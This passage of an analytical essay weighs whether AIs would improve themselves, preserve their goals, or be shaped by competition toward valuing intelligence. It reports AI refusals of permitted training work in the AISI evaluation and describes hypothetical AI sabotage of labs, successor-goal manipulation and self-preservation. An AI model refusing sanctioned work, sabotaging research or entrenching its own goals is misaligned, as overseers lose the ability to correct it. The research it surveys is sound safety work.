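The qualification makes the prediction hard to test, because so far AIs have not controlled whether they are improved. Developers decide when to train a new model, and *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) observes that existing models increasingly help by generating training data, evaluating new versions and steering training runs. Continued progress under these conditions doesn't refute Salib.

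A bigger difficulty is that an agent can see a risk and take it anyway. Salib begins his paper with the May 2023 statement calling for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The heads of the three leading AI companies signed it, and their companies kept building more capable systems. Salib blames competition, which could affect AIs too.

### Working out whether to upgrade

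Take the agent from the earlier example that had 100 days to make as many units as possible. It made 1,000 if it started production immediately and 1,800 if it spent 40 days improving itself first. That example assumed the improvement was safe. Now suppose the agent's goals survive the upgrade with probability p, and that otherwise it makes nothing it presently values. It should upgrade if

1,800 × p > 1,000

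which requires p to be more than about 56 per cent. The threshold is lower if a changed agent would still do some good by the original's standards. If it would make 500 units as a by-product of whatever it now wanted, a 38 per cent chance of keeping the goal would be enough.

The agent can also spend time improving its chances. Suppose p is 60 per cent, so upgrading immediately gives an expected total of 1,080 units. If the agent first spends 20 days studying its own workings, it has 80 days left and can make at most 1,250 units with a successful upgrade. But if the study raises p to 95 per cent, the expected total is about 1,190 units, so the study is worthwhile. Omohundro expected this kind of careful deliberation, and Salib's pause is a larger version of it.

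The answer changes if a rival AI is about to become much stronger and will take most of the agent's supplies. Suppose that not upgrading would then yield only 100 units. The agent should now upgrade if p is more than about 6 per cent, which means accepting a chance of up to nearly 94 per cent that it will lose the goal it is trying to serve. To an observer, it would look as reckless as someone who takes Land's pill, but it places no value on intelligence for its own sake.

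With two such agents, each one's best choice may depend on the other's. If p is 30 per cent and a successful upgrade is worth 1,800 units even when both agents upgrade, then upgrading is worth 540 units. Holding back is worth 1,000 units if the other agent also holds back, but only 100 if the other upgrades. Both will therefore hold back if each is confident that the other will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Salib suggests that AI development may have the same structure.

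He thinks AIs might manage this better than people do, partly because there would be few of them at first. They might show one another their code, and an AI facing an exact copy of itself could predict what the copy would do. They might also stop humans from building more capable systems, by corrupting researchers' data or planting bugs in their programs. They would have an extra motive for this, since people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

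Some of this is hard to reconcile with the rest of Salib's argument. If an AI's real goals are hidden in parameters that nobody can read, showing those parameters to another AI won't establish much trust, as he partly concedes in a footnote. AIs that could secretly sabotage every leading laboratory would already be dangerous, even if they used that power only to prevent something worse.

An AI that turned down an upgrade to protect its goals would fit instrumental convergence well and count against Land's will-to-think. The reason for the refusal matters, though. A machine that wanted intelligence for its own sake might also hesitate, for fear that its successor would lose interest in intelligence, though it would not care if the successor lost interest in paperclips. It would have no such fear if it agreed with Land that any sufficiently advanced mind would come to want intelligence anyway.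 The case that would best distinguish the two views is a highly capable machine, with no rivals to fear, that gave up a large gain in intelligence to keep wanting something else.

### Why proof is not enough

An agent could improve itself without risking its goals if it could prove that its successor would keep them. It can't prove this by checking each of the successor's decisions in advance, because an agent that could work them all out would hardly need the successor. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the agent instead needs justified trust that its future self will apply its intelligence to the same goals, in ways the present self cannot foresee. The successor will need the same trust in its own successor, and so on, a pattern that LessWrong's *Tiling agents* calls "tiling".

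Suppose that both agents rely on formal proof, and that the successor acts only when it has proved an action safe. The original would like to conclude that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. But if the two use the same axioms, this means concluding that everything the original can prove is true.

This is a problem because of a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. A consistent system of the usual kind can prove "if I can prove S, then S is true" only when it can already prove S, so it cannot prove this for every statement. To see why, suppose an agent trusts all its own proofs, including any proof it might find that 2 + 2 = 5. Let L be the sentence "If I can prove L, then 2 + 2 = 5."

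1. If the agent could prove L, it could also prove that it had done so. Combining this with L, it could prove that 2 + 2 = 5.
2. The agent trusts its proofs, so it concludes that if it can prove L, then 2 + 2 = 5.
3. But that is exactly what L says, so the agent has now proved L.
4. It follows that 2 + 2 = 5.

The same steps work for any statement, including "this successor is safe". An agent that trusts its successor simply because it trusts its own reasoning can prove anything, so its proofs are worthless. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. The agent could choose a successor with weaker axioms, whose proofs it can trust, but that successor would in turn need a successor with even weaker axioms.

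Trusting future selves without reason causes a different problem. An agent that has to press a button at some point can put it off today because it trusts its later self to press it. If every later self does the same, the agent never presses the button.

The difficulty affects more than a few unusual designs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief behind most models of agents in game theory and computer science become inconsistent once the agents can reason fully about their own reasoning. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency.

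This would probably not restrain a real AI much. The obstacle rules out a certain kind of certainty, but the agent with 100 days needed only a 56 per cent chance. People also educate their children without being able to prove that their own reasoning is sound. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly replaces full certification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

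An agent could instead test its successors, but testing also has limits. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic check that always gives an answer can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof uses a program that runs the check on itself, then does badly if accepted and well if rejected. Adding randomness to the check does not remove this limit.

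A cautious agent could tolerate that result by using a check that sometimes rejects real improvements. It should worry more about another result from Moser and colleagues, who construct a series of upgrades that each raise the score on a limited test but lower true performance. For example, a paperclip maker that tested each successor for a week might keep accepting successors that made more paperclips that week but fewer over the following century.

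### Ways around the risk

An AI could also improve itself without retraining, by running the same program on faster processors or on more of them, which seems unlikely to change its goals. Suppose extra hardware raised the output of the agent with 100 days from 1,000 units to only 1,300, but with a 98 per cent chance of keeping its goals. The expected total would be 1,274, which is better than either making no change or taking the 60 per cent chance of 1,800.

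Salib agrees that this is a relatively safe way to improve, but thinks it would be slow and conspicuous if the AI had to build something like a chip factory. He adds that speed alone might change a mind's priorities. For example, a human brain running thousands of times faster than normal would find conversation with ordinary people unbearably slow and might soon take up other interests. These replies seem weaker than his main argument, because an AI can rent computers without building a factory, and an AI that counts paperclips need not get bored as a human would.

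An AI could also make copies of itself to share the work. Salib objects that copies with self-centred goals would compete, and that large groups often behave in ways none of their members intended. But an AI might reduce both risks by giving each copy one short task and then deleting the copy.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an online essay, argues that AIs about as capable as people could begin by building a successor only slightly more capable than themselves, and that they could do far more alignment research in a few months than humans have done so far. This seriously challenges Salib's assumption that alignment would be about as hard for an AI as for us.

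Small risks add up, however. If it took sixty steps to get from 1,000 units to 1,800, and each had a 1 per cent chance of changing the agent's goals, the goals would have about a 55 per cent chance of surviving all sixty. The agent would do slightly better by not improving itself. Smaller steps help only if they reduce the risk by more than they reduce the gain, or if the agent can catch a change before the changed version starts defending its new goals.

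Simple goals may also be easier to pass on. An AI that wants only paperclips has one thing to check in its successor, while an AI with something like human values has many. If so, caution would hold back the AIs we would most like to succeed and do least to stop the single-minded ones. This objection is strong for a machine whose goal is written in code, but less clear for a trained network, where even a goal that is simple to state might be hard to find and copy.

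Finally, developers may upgrade an AI regardless of what it prefers. This weakens Salib's reassurance and also changes the AI's incentives. If a company is going to replace a model next year, the model gains little by declining to improve itself, just like the agent with a dangerous rival. It would have more reason to influence its successor's goals than to try to prevent the successor from being built.

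### What models do when they help to train a successor

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems would use that influence. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute gave four models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and three versions of Anthropic's Claude, simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. Their tasks included producing training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and in some runs that model was the assistant itself. An assistant trying to protect its values could have quietly done the job badly.

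Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. But two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often openly refused to help. When the task involved their own training, they sometimes said an AI should not do such work without proper human approval.

That sounds like the hesitation Salib predicts, but the pattern of refusals doesn't fit it well. Overall, the models refused about as often when the researchers told them they were changing another model. If they feared losing their own goals, they should have refused more often when those goals were at stake. The purpose of the research mattered much more. The absence of sabotage is also less reassuring because the models sometimes suspected a test. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in roughly a quarter to a third of cases, and the early Opus 4.5 in about 13 to 17 per cent.

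Hao and Ho asked models directly what kind of successor they would build. They first trained versions of five openly available models on statements about what the word "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that "I" meant its goal, another its preferences, and others a family of models, a particular set of weights or a single running process. None of the statements expressed a wish or recommended an action.

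Each model then had to configure a more capable successor before it retired. It could make the successor a continuation of itself, or have the successor obey either the old model or the human operator. The original models chose the operator in 96 per cent of their answers. Models that identified with their goal chose the operator in only 46 per cent and made the successor their continuation in 44 per cent. The figures for models that identified with their preferences were similar. Models that identified with their weights or a running process, which the successor could not share, still chose the operator about 85 per cent of the time.

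Another question described each model as the last to hold whatever it identified with, and gave it no option to defer to the operator. In the version about preferences, the original models chose to give the successor their own preferences about 98 per cent of the time. So models that readily handed control to people when given that option still chose their own preferences over different ones when it was unavailable.

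These were hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and the model would be retired whatever it answered. Hao and Ho therefore measured what models say they would pass on to a successor, not whether they would turn down a risky upgrade. The answers may also reflect what the models have read. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that writing about AI can make models behave as it describes. One of its test questions, about a model that could secretly make its successor loyal to its own values, comes from *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast.

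Values can also pass unintentionally from one model to another. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a student model on data from a teacher model that preferred owls, after removing every reference to owls. The student named owls as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for students of a neutral teacher. Violent tendencies spread in the same way. According to IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, the effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same underlying model, so a company might prevent the transfer by starting with a new underlying model.

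Companies may also pass on values by training new models on older models' answers and written reasoning. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* considers the objection that developers choose most of this material because it solves problems, not because of the values it expresses. The owl experiment suggests that the values may be passed on anyway, since the preference for owls spread through data that wasn't chosen to express it. So if a new model has the same goals as its predecessor, that alone is poor evidence that the predecessor tried to preserve them.

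## Does competition favour systems that want intelligence for itself?

Land and his defenders could also argue for their conclusion from competition. Competition could make intelligence the usual final goal of advanced systems even if every machine kept the goal it started with.

The fullest recent version of this argument is in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. In outline:

1. Minds with odd goals are possible, including a brilliant paperclip maximiser.
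2. A mind with a narrow goal has to use resources to keep that goal as its concepts change.
3. A rival that pursues intelligence directly avoids this expense, so it grows faster.
4. Over time, faster growers displace slower ones.
5. Intelligence is therefore the final goal that survives.

lumpenspace calls the expense of keeping a goal an "alignment tax". As its physics changes, a machine must keep working out what still counts as a paperclip. It must also turn down redesigns that would make it more competitive but less devoted to paperclips. Finally, it must go on wanting paperclips after learning that it wants them only because of an accident of training. This last task may be no burden at all, since people who know that their values came from evolution still care about them.

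lumpenspace also argues that intelligence differs from other useful traits. A claw helps an animal in one way of life, but intelligence helps in nearly all of them, including ones its ancestors never tried. A system that stopped improving and filled space with copies of one object would therefore be an easy target for systems that had kept going.

Berglas makes a similar argument in an older LessWrong post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*. In his example, several superintelligent machines are making paperclips when a programming error leaves one of them with no goal except to exist. It no longer wastes resources on paperclips, so it gradually displaces the others. Berglas compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point, since the pencil may stay up for a long time but never stands up again by itself once it falls.

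Berglas thinks the surviving machines will want to exist, while lumpenspace thinks they will want intelligence. A machine might have to sacrifice one goal for the other. If the same reasoning can lead to either conclusion, we need further argument to show which machines would win.

### Spending now or later

Imagine two populations of machines that start out the same size. The growers put all their gains into further growth and expand by 10 per cent a period. The spenders use a tenth of their gains to make paperclips, so they expand by 9 per cent. After n periods, the growers' share of the total is

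1.10^n / (1.10^n + 1.09^n)

which is 71 per cent after 100 periods and 99 per cent after 500. A small difference in growth is enough if it lasts. The spenders have not died out, and by then their population is about five billion billion times its original size. But they hold only a hundredth of the total, and they would struggle to defend it if the growers wanted it.

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson makes a similar point about someone whose actions spread the colour purple. If the purple doesn't help whatever is spreading it, and rivals reproduce faster, the purple will eventually decline too.

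A third population, the savers, wants paperclips as much as the spenders do but makes none for now. Savers reinvest everything and grow by 10 per cent each period. If all three populations start out equal, then after 500 periods the growers and the savers each hold just under half of the total, and the spenders hold about half a per cent. Competition has almost eliminated the machines that made paperclips early, but not the desire for paperclips. As long as savers and growers behave alike, selection cannot favour one over the other.

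Readers of Berglas's post reached the same point. One doubted that a paperclip maker could keep up with a machine that wanted only power, because it would have to divide its growth between paperclips and power. Another replied that this depends on how much each machine prefers rewards now to rewards later. In the example, resources that could make one paperclip today will make 1.1 next period, so a machine will wait if it values a paperclip next period at more than about 0.91 of a paperclip today.

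The same test applies to a machine that values intelligence for its own sake. If it would rather use its computers for deep thought today than build more computers, it will grow more slowly and fall behind. This kind of competition favours machines that put off pursuing their final goals in order to grow, whatever those goals are.

*Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (Carlsmith, 2025) discusses a general form of this reply, which Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy whatever their rivals do. For example, a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximiser can gather resources in the same way and behave differently only at the end.

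It is less clear that the savers would ever stop growing and start making paperclips. If they did, while an equally large population kept growing by 10 per cent per period, that population would hold 99 per cent of the total after about 48 periods and might then take the paperclip factories. Savers that never judged it safe to stop growing might put off making paperclips forever, and we could not tell them apart from machines that no longer wanted any.

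But growth cannot continue at this rate for long. In 500 periods, a tonne of machinery would become about 5 × 10^20 tonnes, roughly three quarters of the mass of Mars. Once the machines have claimed all the matter within reach, saving brings little further growth, so the savers have less reason to wait. If they needed only part of their resources for defence, they could then start making paperclips with the rest.

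lumpenspace accepts that a paperclip maker can do science "for now" without valuing science for its own sake. The essay replies that we also need to know whether its desire for paperclips would survive reflection, new concepts and surprises. This leaves two possible disadvantages for the savers, the resources they use to keep their goal and the risk of losing it anyway.

### What it costs to keep a goal

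Suppose keeping the goal uses up 1 per cent of the savers' gains, so they grow by 9.9 per cent per period instead of 10. The growers would need about 5,000 periods to reach 99 per cent of the total. Growing by 10 per cent per period for that long would multiply a population by about 10^207, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The machines would therefore run out of matter long before faster growth alone reduced the savers to 1 per cent of the total.

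The outcome also depends on whether a larger population must use more resources for this work. Once one machine has worked out what counts as a paperclip in a new theory of physics, it can send the answer to all the others. If the amount used stays fixed at a tenth of what the savers gained in the first period, their population approaches nine tenths of the growers', or about 47 per cent of the total, and stays there however long the race lasts. Checking every machine for errors, however, takes twice as many checks when there are twice as many machines.

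Machines that wanted intelligence for itself would have to do some of the same work as machines with other goals, including working out what counts as success. One reader pointed out that there are endlessly many ways to become more intelligent, just as there are endlessly many branches of mathematics to explore. Such a machine would have to decide whether a million quick minds are better than one deep one, and whether a huge unused memory counts at all. It would have to reconsider these questions whenever its concepts changed, whereas a machine that wanted paperclips might find its goal easier to recognise.

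A narrow goal can even save resources. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that an agent need not learn about parts of its environment that are irrelevant to its goal, and can exploit patterns that recur in its task. The post traces this to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method of learning or searching beats the others on average across all possible problems. The future might hold a few general systems or many specialised ones, depending on how much performance a system loses by being general.

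A narrow system benefits from ignoring most things only while it can stay in its niche. A paperclip maker that has to defeat rivals across a galaxy needs to understand physics, strategy and its rivals, so it can't ignore much. lumpenspace is probably right that it would have to be a generalist, but a generalist can still have a simple goal, such as making paperclips.

If the competition argument is sound, humane goals may be at risk well before a goal like making paperclips. Carlsmith suggests that agents with good values might lose because they refuse to lie, or because they have frail human beings to protect. They might also reject a winning strategy that involved great suffering. A paperclip maximiser has none of these constraints.

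### Where drifting goals would stop

Even if savers and growers expand at the same rate, the savers' share of the population will shrink if some savers lose their goal and become growers while no growers become savers. Suppose the two populations start equal. If one saver in a thousand becomes a grower each period, the savers' share falls from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent after 500 periods. If only one in a million does, their share is still 49.98 per cent.

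This is the best form of Berglas's pencil argument, because it doesn't depend on any difference in growth. It works only if systems lose the goal fairly often and much more easily than they regain it. Computers can copy files with error rates far below one in a million, but a machine that repeatedly redesigns itself takes a larger risk with each redesign than it would by copying itself.

The argument also depends on Berglas's assumption that a paperclip maker without its goal falls back on wanting to exist. A program with a damaged goal might equally well want staples, or do nothing. Natural selection would remove the programs that did nothing, but programs that wanted staples and were willing to delay making them would compete as well as any others.

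A reader of Berglas's post suggested that drift would continue only until a machine reached a goal that it guarded against further drift. This would favour machines with good safeguards, whatever their goals. A machine whose goal happened to be staples when its safeguards became effective would keep that goal. On this view, drift ends in the kind of fixed, arbitrary goal that Land thinks cannot last.

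Another reader doubted that any precise set of values could remain fixed if survival required constant adaptation. Some contributors thought that machines would gain an advantage by making copies with slightly different values and letting the fittest spread. But adapting to a new danger usually means changing methods rather than values. A paperclip maker that needs a new kind of weapon can design one and still want only paperclips. Varying the values of its copies would help it only if some rival's values made a better strategy possible, and even then it could usually adopt the strategy without the values.

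Carlsmith mentions one exception, an agent that does not care what its descendants value. It saves the resources that other agents use to keep their descendants' values from drifting, and no careful agent can do the same without giving up on preserving its values. But such an agent does not protect intelligence either, because it has no objection to its descendants becoming less intelligent if that lets them spread faster.

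### Whether the winners would be intelligent

Liron Shapira, who hosts a series of debates about AI risk, asked lumpenspace in *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)* (2026) whether the winners among many competing AIs would be those that "pour everything into survival and replication". lumpenspace answered that the winners would be those that "pour everything into intelligence, obviously", because whoever has more intelligence wins in the long run.

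The answer leaves out the resources needed to acquire and run intelligence. Suppose some machines use a fifth of their resources for thinking and the rest for building, and grow by 10 per cent a period. Others use two fifths for thinking, so they make better plans but build fewer factories, and grow by only 9 per cent. By the same arithmetic as for the spenders, the more intelligent machines hold about 1 per cent of the total after 500 periods.

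In some environments, extra thinking might bring in several times the resources it uses. But in any environment there is likely to be a point past which more thinking slows growth. A machine that put everything into intelligence would go past that point, and would grow more slowly because of the resources it used on thought.

A defender of lumpenspace could say that an intelligent system needs the ability to think hard when this is useful, not a habit of thinking hard all the time. That design is sensible, but it treats intelligence as a means. A machine that stops thinking when more thought would slow its expansion wants expansion. It could still value intelligence for itself, and hold back only until it was safe to think as much as it liked. But it would then compete exactly as well as a paperclip maker that put off making paperclips until it was safe.

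One reader of lumpenspace's essay used ants as a counterexample. Ants have been very successful because they suit their surroundings, even though they can adapt only through slow biological evolution. Small programs might do better still, since they could copy themselves using almost no resources and take useful parts from competitors much more reliably than animals exchange genes. Huge numbers of fast, varied and fairly simple agents might then outcompete a few brilliant ones.

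lumpenspace replied that ants are not competing with us to rule the universe. If they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This is probably true of any particular species of ant, but our record against simple organisms is mixed. People have deliberately eradicated only one human disease, smallpox, while many bacteria have become resistant to the drugs we use against them. Those bacteria do not rule anything, but selection rewards whatever lasts and spreads, whether or not it rules.

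Carlsmith extends the worry about spread by imagining "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn all its fuel to travel 1 per cent faster to the next one. A saver would be reluctant to copy them, because that would destroy the galaxy it wants for paperclips. A machine that wanted intelligence would be just as reluctant, since the burnt fuel could have powered its computers.

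Savers therefore do not always compete on equal terms with growers, and lumpenspace is partly right about this. Carlsmith sees a general pressure toward valuing useful things for their own sake, because this may bring a competitive advantage. But locusts value growth, and they need intelligence only as far as it helps them grow.

How much intelligence a system needs to compete is uncertain. A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that a superintelligence might find it most efficient to release a simple, self-copying blight in each galaxy it reached. Carlsmith accepted that such "locusts" need not be superintelligent, but thought they would eventually have to be clever if they met capable opponents and unfamiliar problems. He also doubted that there is a single scale of competitiveness. A shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses on land, so the winner can depend on where rivals meet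 and in what order.

If defence is easy, speed matters less. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of Carlsmith's talk thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defenders would have the advantage in space. On that view, leaving locusts alone might lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. The figure is a guess, but it shows how much the argument depends on the physics of interstellar war, which nobody has experienced.

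lumpenspace offers human civilisation as evidence that competition leads to a love of understanding. Evolution gave people an urge to explore the next valley and to impress one another, and these urges have since led to particle accelerators, rockets and abstract mathematics. An alien who saw the Large Hadron Collider would hardly guess that its builders came from a process that selected for finding food and mates.

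The example of mathematicians may support the opposite conclusion. In the debate with lumpenspace, Shapira described the present as a lull in which humanity is so far ahead of other animals that few people or cultures are trying hard to survive and reproduce. Hanson calls this the "dream time". People can devote their lives to mathematics because competition is weak, and mathematicians do not seem to be outbreeding everyone else. If harsh competition returned, curiosity with no practical use might be among the first traits to disappear.

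lumpenspace disputes that there has been a lull, on the grounds that cultural evolution has taken over from genetic evolution and is much faster. Cultures with good science have certainly gained power over others. But governments and companies pay for most science because they expect weapons, medicines and profits from it, so their success shows the value of intelligence as a means.

### When one system has already won

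All these forms of competition require at least two systems. If the first superintelligent machine becomes a singleton, it can prevent rivals from appearing, so its goal will face no competition.

A head start could matter more than a difference in growth rate. If a population growing by 9 per cent per period begins 100 periods before one growing by 10 per cent, it will be about 5,500 times as large as its rival when the rival appears. The rival then needs roughly 940 periods to catch up, even if nobody attacks it. Readers of Berglas's post expected an established paperclip maker to destroy competing AIs while they were young, because that would lead to more paperclips.

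lumpenspace's first answer, that holding power takes continued thought, does not show that a paperclip maker would change its goal. One reader also questioned whether holding power would be so hard. The largest organised powers have controlled a growing share of the Earth's resources over time, and a stable singleton might exist before anyone settled space. It would then spread into surroundings that were much the same everywhere.

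In reply, lumpenspace proposed the term "Lonelyton" for a world order in which one agency has effective control but is not perfectly stable. Rome, Calvin's Geneva and the British Empire were Lonelytons within smaller worlds, and none of them escaped selection. A future one would either keep becoming more intelligent or stagnate and break up into competing parts.

These precedents are weak, because human rulers die and their successors want different things. Empires also contain millions of people who never shared the ruler's aims, whereas a machine could fill every important position with copies of itself. If its domain broke up, the systems that replaced it might all still want paperclips. In that case, competition could not favour systems that want intelligence for itself until some appeared by accident.

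Berglas thinks that selection would begin inside the machine, among its many components. Any component that started to improve itself would come to dominate the rest. Something like this happens in animals when a cell begins to multiply for itself and causes cancer. But bodies have defences against such cells, and some whales live for more than a century despite having vastly more cells than we do. A machine that understood its own design could look for such components deliberately.

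A defence of this kind does not need to last forever to matter. If a paperclip maker ruled for a billion years before its domain broke up, its goal would have determined what happened to humanity and a large part of the galaxy.

A commenter on a draft of lumpenspace's essay thought the whole dispute depends on whether a singleton can keep its goal. The commenter thought a singleton could not keep every goal, because some, such as making the world beautiful, might contain hidden contradictions. But with enough time, money and power, the commenter argued, engineers could write a sufficiently narrow goal in a strict programming language and build it permanently into a chip. If that is right, the easiest goals to lock in would be the simple, pointless ones that lumpenspace considers least likely to last.

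## Does intelligence feed its own growth?

In the race between growers and savers, each population grew by a fixed percentage each period, no matter how intelligent its machines became. If more intelligent machines also found improvements faster, that percentage would rise, as Good expected in 1965. Whether it rises depends on how hard improvements are to find, not on the machines' goals.

### The return on reinvested thought

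Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats Good's claim as a question about investment. If a system uses its intelligence to improve its own hardware or software, how much further improvement will the extra intelligence bring?

Yudkowsky begins with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, so the number doubled in about 1,150 rounds. This took two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late and lengthened the average round. If the reaction had not depended on these late neutrons, the same ratio would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as how much growth it produces. An AI that can rewrite its software or rent more computers might finish a round in hours, while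 one that must wait for a new chip factory would take much longer.

A simple equation shows how much depends on the return. Let I be a system's intelligence, measured on some scale, and t the time in years:

dI/dt = c × I^k

The left side is the rate of improvement, c sets the overall pace, and k shows how strongly the rate depends on the intelligence the system already has. (Yudkowsky also uses the letter k, but for the number of new neutrons per neutron.) If I starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year, it grows as follows:

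| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | infinite |

When k is 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. When k is 0.5, intelligence still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When k is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and intelligence becomes infinite after ten years. The three curves are fairly close after five years, so it is hard to estimate k from the early part of a curve.

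No real process can reach infinity. With k at 2, the rise from 100 to 1,000 would take 33 days, the next tenfold rise about three days, and the one after that eight hours. Well before then, the system would have to wait for experiments to finish or for somebody to build more computers, and the equation would no longer describe it. The argument for an intelligence explosion only requires growth to speed up for long enough to leave human ability far behind.

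The exponent combines two opposing effects. A more intelligent system does more research, but it also uses up the easiest improvements, so the next ones take more work. Suppose each time a system doubles its intelligence, it can do twice as much research a year. If the next doubling also requires twice as much research, the two effects cancel and k is 1. If it requires four times as much, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and if it requires one and a half times as much, each takes three-quarters as long.

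All this assumes that intelligence has a natural scale, which Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, denies. A one-degree Celsius rise is the same amount of added heat anywhere on the thermometer, but no measure of AI ability has such uniform units. In chess, for example, a gain of 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a program that gains 100 points every year improves linearly by its rating and exponentially by its odds. Any claim about k therefore depends on the choice of scale.

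### Many contributors and harder problems

In 2008, in his collected debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that used its tools to make better tools, kept the improvements to itself, and planned to take over most of the world's industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team gave the public its first look at the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

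Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He saw no reason why this should be different for a small team of AIs or a single AI.

Yudkowsky answered that the important difference was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's tools had not. A computer mouse makes an engineer slightly faster, but the engineer still has to invent the next tool.

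Hanson was probably right that improvement comes from thousands of small insights, but this does not rule out strong feedback. A company that can run enough copies of an AI may be able to use them to produce those insights. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research teams were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. Hanson's objection is stronger against the idea that one project will leave all the others behind. He pointed out that competitors learn from one another's leaked information and shared standards, which tends to keep them close.

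Before his work on power-seeking, Thorstad argued that progress slows because good ideas get harder to find. One of his examples was that keeping the density of computer chips doubling on schedule took about eighteen times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

That is a large increase, but density doubled about twenty times over the same period, so each doubling made the next only about 16 per cent harder. Denser chips did not supply the extra human researchers this required, but AI researchers run on chips, so a company might be able to run twice as many of them each time density doubles. If so, research effort would grow faster than the difficulty of the problems. Thorstad's evidence shows that human research needs more and more people, but progress could still speed up if the technology being improved also supplies the researchers. He also expected bottlenecks and physical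 limits to slow growth, and these objections are harder to dismiss, because extra researchers help little if they all have to wait for the same factory.

Yudkowsky describes an even more pessimistic possibility, in which a system needs exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. If a million units of work bring 6 units of improvement, and the system adds those 6 to its original million, the new total brings only about 6.000003 units of improvement, so the feedback adds almost nothing. Chess gives this some support, since each doubling of a program's computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points. But chess programs have also improved through better algorithms, and in the years before 2013 the algorithms improved faster than the hardware. Against the pessimistic view, Yudkowsky notes that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to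 modern humans as it had taken to get to *Homo erectus*. This suggests that better brains did not become drastically harder to find, though it is weak evidence about how well a brain could redesign itself.

*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, an older online essay, asked why no program had taught itself chess from nothing but the rules. DeepMind's AlphaZero did that in 2017. One reader raised a more lasting concern, that designing circuits and managing memory involve mathematical problems for which nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best answer. The reader acknowledged that the cases engineers encounter may be much easier, and engineers can usually make do with a good answer.

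### What AI does in the laboratories

These arguments were largely speculative when AI could contribute little to AI research. By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research.

Anthropic measures AI's role in its AI research and development on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy, published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In August 2026 its model Claude "led" about 26 per cent of that work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), AI was at least a collaborator in over 90 per cent of the work but fully autonomous in none of it. Claude also did the rating, so the figures could be off if it tends to overstate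 or understate AI's contribution.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimated how fast OpenAI researchers' use of agents was growing. But agent use is an input to research, and OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than such figures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

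The results are also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

The best evidence about the pace of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

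Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have run at about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

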